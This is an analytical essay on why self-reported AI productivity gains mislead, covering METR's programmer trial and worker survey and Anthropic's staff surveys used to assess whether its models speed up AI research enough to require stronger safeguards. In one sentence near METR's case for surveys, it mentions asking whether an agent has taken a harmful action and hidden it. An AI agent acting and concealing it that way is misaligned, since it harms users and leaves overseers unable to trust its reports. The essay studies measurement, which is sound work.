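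The same distinction complicates the explanation based on effort. *Cognitive offloading* cites a 1994 study by Liu and Wickens, who found that people's estimates of time respond to mental demands, and suggests that a task done with AI simply "does not feel long". That is plausible when people look back on easy work. But METR's programmers knew that they had to log their time, and when people are keeping track of time, easy work should tend to feel longer than hard work. Most of the laboratory research also concerns periods of seconds or minutes, not a month of programming.

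Forecasts can also be too optimistic when people barely have to wait for the AI. In the smaller Stanford study, GPT-4o took about three seconds to reply, but the forecasters still expected AI-assisted work to take nearly a minute less than it did.

### Enjoyment

After the METR trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues conclude that they must have been getting something valuable from it, and think it unlikely that mistaken beliefs about speed are the only reason. One obvious possibility is that they enjoyed using it, but they might also have found it less tiring, expected it to improve, or still believed it was faster. The same reasons could explain why some developers now refuse to work without AI, as METR found in its later trial.

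IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 participants, who called AI models "a big dopamine shortcut button" that might solve a problem in one attempt. He asked whether people keep pressing a button that has a 1% chance of fixing everything. Suppose each press takes a minute and fixing the problem by hand takes 30. With a 1% chance of success, pressing until it works takes 100 minutes on average. Pressing is faster on average only if the chance of success is better than one in 30. People who enjoy pressing the button more than fixing the problem by hand may not work this out.

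This would explain why people use AI too much, but not why they think it saved them time, since someone could enjoy using AI and still know it was slow. Another participant wrote that getting the AI to do repetitive work, such as writing many similar tests, became a kind of game and was more fun than typing the code himself, but that he didn't think it was faster. Looking back, he also found it unsurprising that AI had slowed the work down while feeling like a speedup. He described tasks without AI as uneventful, saying he sat down, started the recording and wrote code without distractions.

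Philipp Burckhardt's reflection on the trial, *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, has the subtitle "Feeling fast, but working slow?" He had been using language models since 2020, so the question also occurs to experienced users.

A 1993 study by Fredrickson and Kahneman, which *Cognitive offloading* also cites, may help link enjoyment to misjudged time. It found that how long a pleasant or unpleasant experience lasts has little effect on how people rate it afterward. If a programmer judges speed from a general impression of how the work went, the extra minutes may barely affect the answer. But the study was about how good or bad an experience seemed, and applying it to estimates of time is a guess. Testing it would require a trial that made AI more or less enjoyable while keeping its speed the same, and nobody has run one.

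### Memory and the imagined time without AI

The causes above mostly concern how people remember the time they spent with AI. METR's programmers had written down how long their AI-assisted tasks took, so their larger source of error may be their estimate of how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The researchers' outline for the exit interview also included reviewing the programmer's logged data before the main questions. Someone who has recently seen those figures is less likely to misremember the time with AI, but still has no record of how long the same tasks would have taken by hand.

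One programmer used AI on a task involving Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project. He had never used them before, and he wrote that the task would have taken him three more hours without AI. He may have been right, since the programmers found AI most helpful with unfamiliar work. But he was guessing, because he didn't also do the task without AI, and three hours is longer than the average task in the trial took from start to finish.

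A single estimate like this can determine the result for a whole set of tasks. Suppose a programmer does ten tasks with AI. Nine take 72 minutes each and would have taken an hour each by hand. The tenth takes an hour, and she believes it would have taken four by hand.

| | Ten tasks with AI | Ten tasks by hand | Time change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth task would have taken 4 hours | 708 min | 780 min | -9% |
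| The tenth task would have taken 2 hours | 708 min | 660 min | +7% |

If she is right that the task would have taken four hours without AI, then AI saved her time overall, even though it slowed her down nine times out of ten. If it would have taken two hours, she lost time overall, and her logs would be the same either way.

The usual explanation for such errors is that striking successes are easier to remember than ordinary delays. This is reasonable, but failures can be striking too. One programmer in METR's study lost an hour or more to an AI's failed attempts at a problem. To show that people remember successes more readily, researchers would need to compare people's recollections of particular tasks with the logs.

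People can also overestimate how long a task would have taken without AI because it went slowly with AI. Having learned how difficult the task was, they may conclude that it would have been slow by any method. The participant who compared AI work to a game had forecast 30 minutes for one task and an hour for another, but with AI they took 4 hours 7 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes. He wondered at first whether they would have taken even longer by hand. He rejected this idea because his estimates had been wrong in both directions in both groups of tasks, and decided that the average over many tasks was a better guide than his sense of any one.

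Assuming that a slow task must have been a hard one is sometimes correct, but it can't be correct on average here, because tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. To believe in a 20% saving while remembering their logged times correctly, the programmers must have thought the average AI-assisted task would have taken about 169 minutes by hand. Their forecasts, which were about 5% too high for unaided work, suggest about 110. If they had the 110 right, they must have remembered the AI-assisted tasks as taking 88 minutes, when their logs showed 135. The exit survey asked only how many times faster or slower AI had made them, so we can't tell whether they overestimated the time by hand, underestimated the time with AI, or did some of both. The first is more likely because they had logged their own times.

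People can also underestimate how long a task would take without AI, as the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' study probably did. Ease, uncounted waiting and enjoyment would all lead people to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, but a poor guess about the time without AI could explain errors in either direction.

Thinking about how hard a job is may also make people expect it to take longer without AI. When Yu and colleagues compared forecasts with recorded times, they randomly varied whether forecasters predicted effort or time first. Those who predicted effort first expected unaided work to take about nine seconds longer, roughly a tenth more, while their forecasts for assisted work barely changed. The researchers varied the order to check their method, and this was one of several comparisons, so the result could easily be a fluke. It is still the only experimental evidence here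 that thinking about effort changes an estimate of time.

### Which causes have the most support

| Cause | Which estimates it affects | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out prompting and checking | Forecasts | Two large experiments, plus the same pattern in METR's forecasts | The experiments used tasks of a few minutes |
| Imagining too long a time without AI | Mostly retrospective estimates | METR's programmers had logs of their time with AI, but not of the alternative | Nobody asked them for the imagined time |
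| Mistaking ease for speed | Both | AI lowered effort much more than time when chance decided who used it | Errors in effort and time did not match, and effort did not fall when people chose AI |
| Enjoyment, or remembering successes | Mostly retrospective estimates | Participants' accounts, and continued use of Cursor | No experiment |
| Not counting the waits | Mostly retrospective estimates | Recordings show some waiting and idle time | Too little waiting, and empty waits usually feel long |

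The order of the middle rows is debatable. Lower effort has more experimental support than a mistaken baseline, but the experiments show only that AI made the work easier, and a mistaken baseline fits METR's numbers better. The causes can also act together. Even if METR's programmers forgot all their waiting and reviewing, they would have had to overestimate the time without AI by about 30% to believe that AI saved them 20% (1.04 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.3).

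If a team already records people's estimates of how long each task took and how long it would have taken without AI, also asking how much effort the task took could separate the two leading explanations for retrospective estimates. If people underestimate the time they spent, and do so most on the tasks they found easy, then ease is misleading them. If they estimate that time about right but overestimate how long the work would have taken without AI, a log of comparable unaided tasks would correct more of the error than timing the AI-assisted work more accurately.

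## Reading the survey question: speed, value and changed tasks

People can give misleading answers to a survey about AI even if they remember their hours perfectly and know exactly how long their work would have taken by hand. When a tool makes certain jobs quicker, people tend to do more of them, including some they would never have started without it. Once the work has changed, "how much faster are you?" has several correct answers, and which one people give depends on how they read the question.

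### One week, four correct answers

Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week. Her core task takes four hours with or without AI. Building a dashboard, an interactive page for exploring data, takes ten hours by hand and one with AI. Before AI, she did ten core tasks a week and built no dashboards. With AI, she does eight core tasks in 32 hours and builds eight dashboards in the other eight. Suppose also that a core task is worth 4 units to her employer and a dashboard 1.5, so an hour of core work is worth 1 unit.

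| Comparison | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for her old work (ten core tasks) | 40 h | 40 h | 1.0x |
| Time for her new work (eight core tasks, eight dashboards) | 112 h | 40 h | 2.8x |
| Number of tasks finished in a week | 10 | 16 | 1.6x |
| Value of a week's work | 40 | 44 | 1.1x |

The 2.8x comes from counting each dashboard as ten hours of work, the time it would have taken to build by hand. But she could have built a dashboard by hand in any earlier week and never did, so she can't have thought it was worth ten hours.

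Her choices put limits on what a dashboard is worth. If she is choosing sensibly, a dashboard is worth at least 1 unit, the value of an hour of core work, because building one now takes her an hour. It is worth at most 10 units, because she built none when each took ten hours. At 1 unit, the value of her week has not changed (1.0x), and at 10 units it is 2.8 times what it was. The two time comparisons are therefore the lowest and highest gains in value that fit her behavior. To find the true gain, we would need to know what a dashboard is worth, which a record of her hours doesn't show.

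### Why value lies between the two speedups

METR states the general rule in its note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones a person would do in a typical day before AI, and new tasks are the ones she chooses once AI is available. *Value uplift* is how many times more valuable her output is with AI. The rule relating these comes from economists' work on the cost of living. When prices change, people buy different things, so last year's shopping basket gives one figure for inflation and this year's gives another, and the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. Here, the hours a task takes correspond to its price, and AI changes them.

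According to *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the rule holds when the person chooses the most valuable mix of tasks that fits in her time, and when doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Without AI, the analyst could have done 1/2.8 of this week's mix in her 40 hours. She chose a different mix, which must have been worth at least as much, so this week's work is worth at most 2.8 times her old work. The lower limit follows in the same way, because she could still do her old mix now, and in less time if AI had sped any of it up.

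In METR's example, an engineer splits his eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, he keeps the same split and goes from four of each to four documents and eight pull requests. The uplift is 1.33x on the old tasks and 1.5x on the new ones. If the value of his day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises to 1.41 times what it was. If a pull request instead takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the three figures become 1.67x, 3x and 2.24x. The gap between the old-task and new-task limits widens as the tools get faster, so the wording of a survey question matters more now than it did when AI saved people a few minutes at a time.

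The rule can fail when people choose badly. If the analyst's dashboards are really worth half a unit each, her week is worth 36 units instead of 40, a value uplift of 0.9x, which is below both time comparisons. METR acknowledges that people allocate their time according to perceived uplift, which may differ from real uplift. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, adds that convenience, fun and company policy might also lead people to spend time on code that does little for their research. A perception gap can therefore distort both what people report and how they spend their time.

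### Tasks that are only worth doing when they are cheap

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people do only because AI has made it quick. The analogy comes from Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which compares AI to cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. A Toyota owner who now drives a Cadillac is better off, but by less than the old difference in price.

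Cunningham, who works at METR, supposes that he spends five minutes a day getting a chatbot to review research literature, which would take him eight hours by hand. He could say that he does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he thinks his real productivity gain is much lower, because without AI he would not do most of the tasks it speeds up. In *Formal Uplift*, one of the two authors describes building personal apps in minutes that would once have taken months. He had written almost no personal software before, which suggests that the apps were not worth much to him relative to the time they would have taken. In cases like this, the uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

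In METR's analysis of coding transcripts, one staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and found that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand. Staff at Anthropic estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without AI (Anthropic, 2025). Kwa's examples of such work at METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He also points out that, if people choose sensibly, such code must be worth at least 1/25 as much as ordinary code that takes as long to write by hand, because most people at METR get less than a 25x speedup on it.

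New work can be substantial, however. METR notes that a speed question can miss the higher-value tasks that AI makes possible. If a researcher with no training in web design now publishes an interactive tool that others rely on, "how long would this have taken without AI?" has no sensible answer, because she could not have done it. Such gains seem to be common. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, 48% of those who described a specific productivity effect named a wider range of abilities as the main benefit, compared with 40% who named speed, according to The Decoder.

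Surveys often ask what share of people's work involves AI, and readers then combine that share with a speedup. The result depends on whether the share describes the work people did before AI or the work they do now. Cunningham illustrates this with a way of turning lead into gold that cuts the price of gold by 99%. Judging by her old spending, someone who never bought gold seems to gain nothing. If she now spends 1% of her income on gold, she seems to have become about twice as rich, because everything she now buys would have cost about twice her income at the old price.

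He also calculates the effect for work. In his model, the gain in output is

output with AI ÷ output without AI = (1 − s + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here *s* is the share of time the sped-up work took before AI, *β* is the speedup on that work, and *ε* is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one kind of work can replace another. The table gives the gain in output from a 5x speedup on 10% of someone's time.

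| Elasticity | If it was 10% of her time before AI | If it is 10% of her time now |
|---|---|---|
| 0: each piece of fast work needs a matching piece of slow work | 8.7% | 40% |
| 1: she divides her time as before | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2: she moves time toward the fast work | 40% | 8.7% |

If a worker has shifted time toward the tasks AI speeds up, and they take 10% of her week now but took only about 2% before, speeding them up could not have added much. Cunningham guesses that AI's effects mostly involve this kind of shift. When it happens, estimates based on a survey of current time shares will overstate the gain unless the analysis accounts for the shift.

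### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

In its survey of February to April 2026, METR asked one question about speed and three about value to keep the two apart. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months. The table shows what each question asks a person to imagine and how the analyst should answer it.

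| Question | What the respondent must imagine | Analyst's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: how long the same tasks would take without AI | Doing last month's list by hand, dashboards included | 2.8x |
| Months: how long it would take without AI to deliver "equally valuable work" | A different list, chosen without AI, that is worth as much | 1.1 months |
| Copies: how many people "just like you" but without AI the team would need to hire | Colleagues who share out that different list | 1.1 people |
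| Fraction: how much of the value she would have delivered without AI | Her best month without AI, compared with last month | 91%, or 1.1x |

The median answer to the speed question was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. In a 40-hour week, 1.4x equals an extra 16 hours of unaided work, 2x equals 40 and 3x equals 80. The apparent benefit can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 depending on which value question is used, even though all three cover the same people's work in the same month.

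Some of the results surprised METR. Answers to the months and fraction questions did not match well, though they should, because someone who needs two months to produce a month's worth of value would produce half of it in one. METR also expected higher answers to the copies question than to the months question, since several people lose time coordinating, but it found no clear sign of this.

METR had also expected a larger gap between speed and value. In its example, an academic spends four hours of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even with no speedup on anything else, that academic's speed uplift is 3.9x (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). If many respondents had done such work, the median speed answer should have been well above 3x. Respondents may have done less of it than METR supposed, or left it out when they thought about their month.

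Respondents may also have answered the value questions with speed in mind. METR suspects that people commonly think in terms of speed, and the months question encourages this by beginning with "How long would it have taken you". If respondents did so, the value medians are too high. METR also defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and these people may disagree. The analyst, for example, may value her dashboards more than her manager does.

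One of the value questions also covered other years. The median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the 1.3x is close to the roughly 32% speedup that programmers perceived in its 2025 trial, when people did not seem to be changing their tasks much because of AI. But this agreement gives little reassurance about the 1.3x estimate, because those programmers' impression was wrong.

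### Who answered, and which answers METR removed

METR found most of its respondents through GitHub, academic and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was far higher among METR staff and their contacts. METR warns that people who finish a long survey may have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views on it. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if heavy users were also more likely to reply, the medians overstate the gains among technical workers in general.

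The raw data covered 359 people. METR gave each response points for suspicious features and removed the ten that scored more than five. The features included hours that added up to at least 150% of the person's working time, more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, and a reported gain in speed alongside a reported loss in value. About two-thirds of respondents had at least one such feature. Most of METR's main results do not depend on how strict the filter is, but the median speed answer of 3x can change with it.

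Respondents also lost points if their value uplift fell from one year to the next, so someone whose gains had really shrunk would look slightly more careless than someone whose gains had grown. The filter removed only ten people, so this can't have changed the medians much, but a stricter filter of the same kind could produce a rising trend by itself. METR found that the forecast for 2027 rose somewhat under very tight filters.

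### What the internal checks can catch

The answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, so people who claimed a large gain on one tended to claim a large gain on another. This makes it unlikely that they were typing random numbers, but the numbers could still be wrong, since someone who doubles every estimate will be consistent. Respondents could also have guessed that METR was comparing their answers and adjusted them to match.

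METR examined the seven respondents who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two value questions, and confirmed none of their claims. Two had public work that METR could look at, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain, or at least that the far more valuable work was not visible. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what AI had done did not fit its sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity, not value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. The researchers knew what each person had claimed when they looked at the work, and they admit that this kind of review leaves much room for bias. Seven extreme cases are also weak evidence on whether the typical answer of 1.4x to 2x is inflated.

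METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suggests that knowing about the 2025 trial may have led them to lower their estimates toward the truth, and it leans weakly toward this explanation. But knowing about the trial may also have led them to lower their estimates too far. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or have less freedom to move to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. Researchers could test whether knowing about the trial matters by describing it to a random half of respondents before they answer. If that half gave lower figures, we would know that the information changes people's answers, but we would still need some measure of output to learn which half was more accurate.

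The survey also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. If pay matched output, a worker would lose 29% of her pay by giving up a 1.4x multiplier and 50% by giving up 2x, so the answer fits the low end of the value range. This may be a coincidence. Employers receive most of the value of faster work, so a worker could reasonably offer far less than her AI tools are worth. She could also offer more if she finds the work unpleasant without them. The question was hypothetical, and METR had an AI model estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations instead of asking what they earned. Some respondents were willing to pay more than their whole estimated salary. METR treats the result as weak evidence that the answers are broadly consistent.

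### METR's case for surveys, and its advice

METR argues that surveys are worth running because other kinds of evidence have different faults. Benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI, are cheap to repeat but cover a narrow range of work and may overstate what AI does in practice. Records of how people use AI are plentiful, but they only cover tasks where people chose to use it.

Even a randomized trial does not measure value uplift directly. METR notes that the tasks in its own trials were probably somewhere between old and new, because developers listed them knowing that they might or might not have AI. Its pilot gives everyone the same fixed research task, which keeps the task from changing but also means the pilot can't show what people would choose to do with the time they save. Researchers can ask about that in a survey, along with how people review AI's work and whether an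 agent has ever taken a harmful action and hidden it.

This is a good argument for asking people what they do with AI, and for repeating the questions with the same people every year, but a weaker one for trusting the absolute figure in any one answer. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same participants, which would let it compare the 2.5x forecast with what they report in 2027. That would test whether their answers hold up over time, though both figures would still be self-reports.

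METR mainly advises other survey designers to define the quantity carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. It also suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers themselves, using a large enough sample, and keeping the questionnaire shorter than its own. To make people take the salary question more seriously, it proposes actually taking away some people's AI tools for a month, with a known probability. It would also ask what people would pay to keep other tools, such as the internet or their calendar. If they would also give up a third of their salary for the calendar, the figure for AI would mean much less.

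A survey question that looks precise can still be read in several ways. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks how much more people get done "in the same time". The analyst could truthfully answer 10% more if she counted value, 60% more if she counted tasks, or 180% more if she counted the hours her work would have taken by hand. The highest available answer is "more than 100%", so someone at 2.1x and someone at 10x would choose the same answer.

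### Questions to ask of a survey figure

- What did the researchers ask people to compare? If they asked how long the same tasks would take without AI, the figure is a speedup on new tasks, and the gain in value is probably smaller. If the question mentions only "productivity", different people will have answered different questions.
- How much of the work would nobody have done without AI, and what is that a share of? The analyst's dashboards are 20% of her hours, half of her finished tasks and 71% of the time her week would have taken by hand.
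- Could people have done the work at all without AI? If not, any multiplier they gave is an invention, and a description of the new work is more useful.
- What answers could people choose from, and was the top one high enough for the largest claims?
- How many people did the researchers ask, how did they find them, and whose answers did they remove?
- Did the same people answer the same question at an earlier date? If the wording or the respondents changed, part of the apparent trend may come from that.
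- Has anyone compared the answers with something outside the survey, such as recorded times or finished work? Agreement between two questions in the same survey does not count.

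## Judging productivity surveys of staff at AI companies

Anthropic regularly asks its staff how much Claude helps them. It uses the answers, along with other evidence, to judge whether its models are speeding up AI research enough to require stronger safeguards. Errors in these surveys could matter more than in an ordinary workplace survey. Overestimates may make the company worry too early, while underestimates may lead it to miss the point when each model starts to make the next one arrive sooner.

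### What Anthropic asked

The "50% productivity boost" comes from Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers. Smaller surveys followed for the system cards of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 4x figure in the Mythos Preview card comes from what METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. The card gives a geometric mean, an average found by multiplying the answers instead of adding them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated about four times as much output, and The State of AI specifies that the comparison was with working without AI. The median and the geometric mean probably summarize the same poll.

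| Survey | Who answered | What Anthropic asked about | Answer | Speed, output or value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 study | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they get done in the same time | Mean 1.5x | Output |
| Opus 4.5 card | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Productivity gain | Median 2x, mean 3.2x | Undefined |
| Opus 4.6 card | 16 technical staff from a wider range of roles | Productivity gain | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x | Undefined |
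| Mythos Preview card, larger poll | About 130 technical staff | Productivity gain compared with no AI | Geometric mean about 4x | Undefined in the card, output in press reports |
| Mythos Preview card, smaller survey | 18 staff | Whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance after three months of work on its tools | None of these |

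Later cards describe the conclusion differently. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that in automated AI research the model "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, so the June judgment presumably applies to it too.

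No question in the table is about value. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff answer by imagining how long their current tasks would take without AI. If so, the analyst with the dashboards would report a 2.8x speedup, although the value of her week's work rose by a tenth.

The answer options in the 2025 survey may also have pushed the average up. For the question about the previous year, Anthropic offered six sizes of gain, one option for no significant change and one for getting less done, so a slight slowdown had to be reported with the same answer as a slowdown by half. For current gains, 14% of respondents chose above 100%, and the average depends on the number used for that answer. Counting them as 300% instead of 100% would raise the average by 28 percentage points.

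The 2025 answers are at least plausible together. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done. If the 59% is a share of their present hours, the work they do with Claude goes 1.85 times as fast (0.41 + 0.59 × 1.85 ≈ 1.5). They recalled using Claude in 28% of their work a year earlier, for a 20% gain, which implies 1.7x on that work. Their answers suggest that the gain grew mostly because they used Claude for more things, with little change in how much it helped each time. This calculation is rough because it treats the average answers as if they came from one person.

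### Who answered

For the 2025 study, Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. It warns that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply.

The two small surveys show how much an average can depend on who is surveyed. In the Opus 4.5 survey, Anthropic reports a mean gain of 220%, but nine of the 18 respondents reported gains below 100%, so the other nine must have averaged more than 340%, or 4.4x. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately recruited more than just the heaviest users, and the mean fell to 152%. If one of the 16 respondents gave the highest answer of 700%, the other 15 averaged only about 115%.

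Anthropic describes the Opus 4.6 estimates as more modest than those from earlier surveys of "superusers". The mean was lower, but the median was 100% both times. The newer model may have helped everyone more, while the new respondents gained less because they used it less heavily, and these two effects would offset each other. Anthropic notes in a footnote that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model cannot judge it well.

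The 2.5x for Opus 4.6 and the 4x for Mythos Preview also aren't directly comparable, because the first is an ordinary mean and the second is a geometric mean, which is lower whenever people's answers differ. Two people who report 1x and 9x have an ordinary mean of 5x and a geometric mean of 3x. The reported gain therefore probably grew by more than the 60% difference between the two figures, but the respondents were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

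The Opus 4.5 respondents each spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks before giving an estimate. That is more careful than answering a Slack message, but two hours of testing cannot show how a month of work will go, so their estimates were partly forecasts.

### How Anthropic checked the answers

In the 2025 study, Anthropic compared the reported 50% gain with the number of pull requests merged per engineer per day, which had risen by 67% when the engineering organization adopted Claude Code. Anthropic says this "roughly corroborates" the survey. But staff reported their gains relative to working without AI, and they said they were already 20% more productive a year earlier. The comparable survey figure is therefore the increase from 1.2x to 1.5x, which is 25%, well below the 67% rise in pull requests. Staff may have underestimated their progress, or pull requests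 may have become smaller.

Anthropic also asked how Claude affected people's time and output on each kind of task. The average respondent reported spending less time and producing more in almost every category. But some reported spending much more time on tasks they did with Claude, often because they had to debug its code or work to understand it. Others said they spent longer because they tested their code more thoroughly or persisted with problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic accepts that the reported savings may reflect errors of perception, and advises readers to take the self-reports "with a grain of salt".

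Anthropic asked 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Several of the five more optimistic respondents had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as a very low estimate of their own productivity gain. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then stated that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

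METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's follow-up procedure. Anthropic contacted only the people whose survey answers implied more risk, and an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. It learned that one of the five people contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below the threshold and one unclear.

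In Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, the lowest answer people could choose was a chance below 50%, which covered both someone who thought replacement was impossible and someone who gave it a 45% chance. The survey also opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a safety level that requires stronger protections. The key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thinks this wording may have led people to understate what the model could do. It recommends neutral wording, a bigger sample and an option for a chance below 1%. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low, but bases this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

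Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversations for Mythos Preview, though it suspects they would again have lowered the numbers. Five of 18 people said the model could replace an entry-level colleague now or had an even chance of doing so soon. Before follow-up, five of 16 had said the same of Opus 4.6. The shares are nearly equal, although the typical reported productivity gain had roughly doubled. With so few people, the survey could easily miss a real change in opinion.

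The most informative check in the Mythos Preview card covered specific achievements. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. Anthropic notes that it looked only at positive claims, so its check could find exaggerations but not overlooked contributions.

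### Dividing by 1.5

In METR's first trial, work with AI took about 1.5 times as long as the programmers believed. It is tempting to use this number to correct other self-reports. If Anthropic's staff report a 2x speedup, the corrected figure is

2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.3x

An eight-hour task would then take six hours with AI, not the four that staff believe. This calculation is a useful test of how much the conclusion depends on the self-report, but it is not a sound estimate, because the two cases differ in almost every way.

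- **People.** METR studied 16 open-source programmers, most of them new to the main tool. Anthropic's staff use Claude every day.
- **Tools.** The trial used early-2025 models in a code editor. The Mythos Preview poll was about an agent that could do far more without supervision.
- **Tasks.** Chance decided when METR's programmers could use AI. Anthropic's staff decide for themselves, and some of what they do with Claude is work they would otherwise have skipped.
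- **Question.** METR's programmers estimated the change in time on tasks they had just done. Anthropic's staff estimated their "productivity".

The correction also assumes that people exaggerate by the same factor whatever the true gain. If people instead tend to guess a moderate gain regardless of the true one, METR's programmers might have reported 1.5x for tools that made them twice as fast, and dividing their answer by 1.5 would make the estimate worse.

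Other studies that compared estimates with recorded times give very different corrections. The table applies each correction to reported speedups of 2x and 4x.

| Source of the ratio | Reported speedup ÷ measured speedup | 2x becomes | 4x becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, forecasts for short chores | 2.1 | 0.95x | 1.9x |
| METR's first trial, high end of the interval | 1.7 | 1.2x | 2.3x |
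| METR's first trial, main result | 1.5 | 1.3x | 2.7x |
| METR's first trial, low end of the interval | 1.3 | 1.6x | 3.1x |
| No error | 1.0 | 2x | 4x |
| Peng and colleagues, if people meant 35% less time | 0.68 | 2.9x | 5.9x |
| Peng and colleagues, if people meant 35% more speed | 0.60 | 3.4x | 6.7x |

The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' experiment underestimated their speedup, so applying their ratio raises the reported figure. Depending on which study's ratio is used, a reported 2x could correspond to a slight slowdown or more than a threefold speedup. These ratios come from a handful of studies on different work, so the table does not show how likely each outcome is. It also has no ratio for experienced staff using 2026 agents on their own projects, which is the one a reader would need.

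A further correction might convert estimates of speed into estimates of value. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median speed answer was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median value answers. If Anthropic's staff meant speed when they said 4x, a similar ratio would imply a gain in value of 1.9x to 2.7x. Dividing again by METR's 1.5 gives 1.2x to 1.8x. Each division adds uncertainty, though, and the value answers are also self-reports.

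Anthropic could replace these borrowed ratios with one of its own if a few dozen staff estimated and timed their tasks for a few weeks.

### Whether staff are good judges

Anthropic's staff know their own work and have more practice with the newest models than almost anyone outside the company. They also criticized the models in the surveys for the system cards, saying that Claude lacked taste, struggled to manage week-long tasks and lost track of large codebases. No one in the Opus 4.6 survey rated the improvement over Opus 4.5 as larger than the previous one. People who simply wanted to promote the product would probably have answered differently.

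However, METR's first trial showed that people who know their work well can still misjudge how AI affects their speed. Anthropic argues that its staff differ from METR's programmers because they keep for themselves the kinds of tasks on which those programmers lost time, such as those that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large codebase. If so, AI should help them more than it helped METR's programmers, but that is no reason to think they estimate its effect more accurately. METR's programmers were also free to work without AI, and their estimates were still inaccurate.

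Staff also have reasons to be optimistic about the speedup. They build the product they are rating, and their answers to the 2025 survey were not anonymous. In interviews, they said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring, so they see it mostly where it does well. They estimated that they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with it, and they may overestimate how long dull tasks would have taken without it.

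Employees also have interests that could push their answers down. One said it felt like coming to work each day "to put myself out of a job", and someone with that worry might prefer to believe that the model is less useful. The wording of the Opus 4.6 survey may also have lowered answers. The same questionnaire could therefore be biased upward on "how much does it help you?" and downward on "could it replace a colleague?"

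### Why a 4x gain can mean less than twice the progress

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it treated a median productivity gain below 3x as one of two conditions for ruling out the automation of AI research. The 4x gain reported for Mythos Preview would have failed that condition. Anthropic had said the thresholds were likely to change, and for Mythos Preview it instead asked whether the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress through automation, for example by doubling its pace.

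The new test is closer to what people worry about, but it depends much more on how staff productivity turns into progress. Anthropic argues that progress increases far less than productivity does. Researchers must test promising ideas in large experiments, and faster coding does not supply the computing power for them. Each additional unit of research effort also tends to yield less than the one before. Anthropic estimates that a 4x gain in staff productivity produces less than a 2x gain in overall progress, and that reaching 2x would take a staff gain roughly ten times as large.

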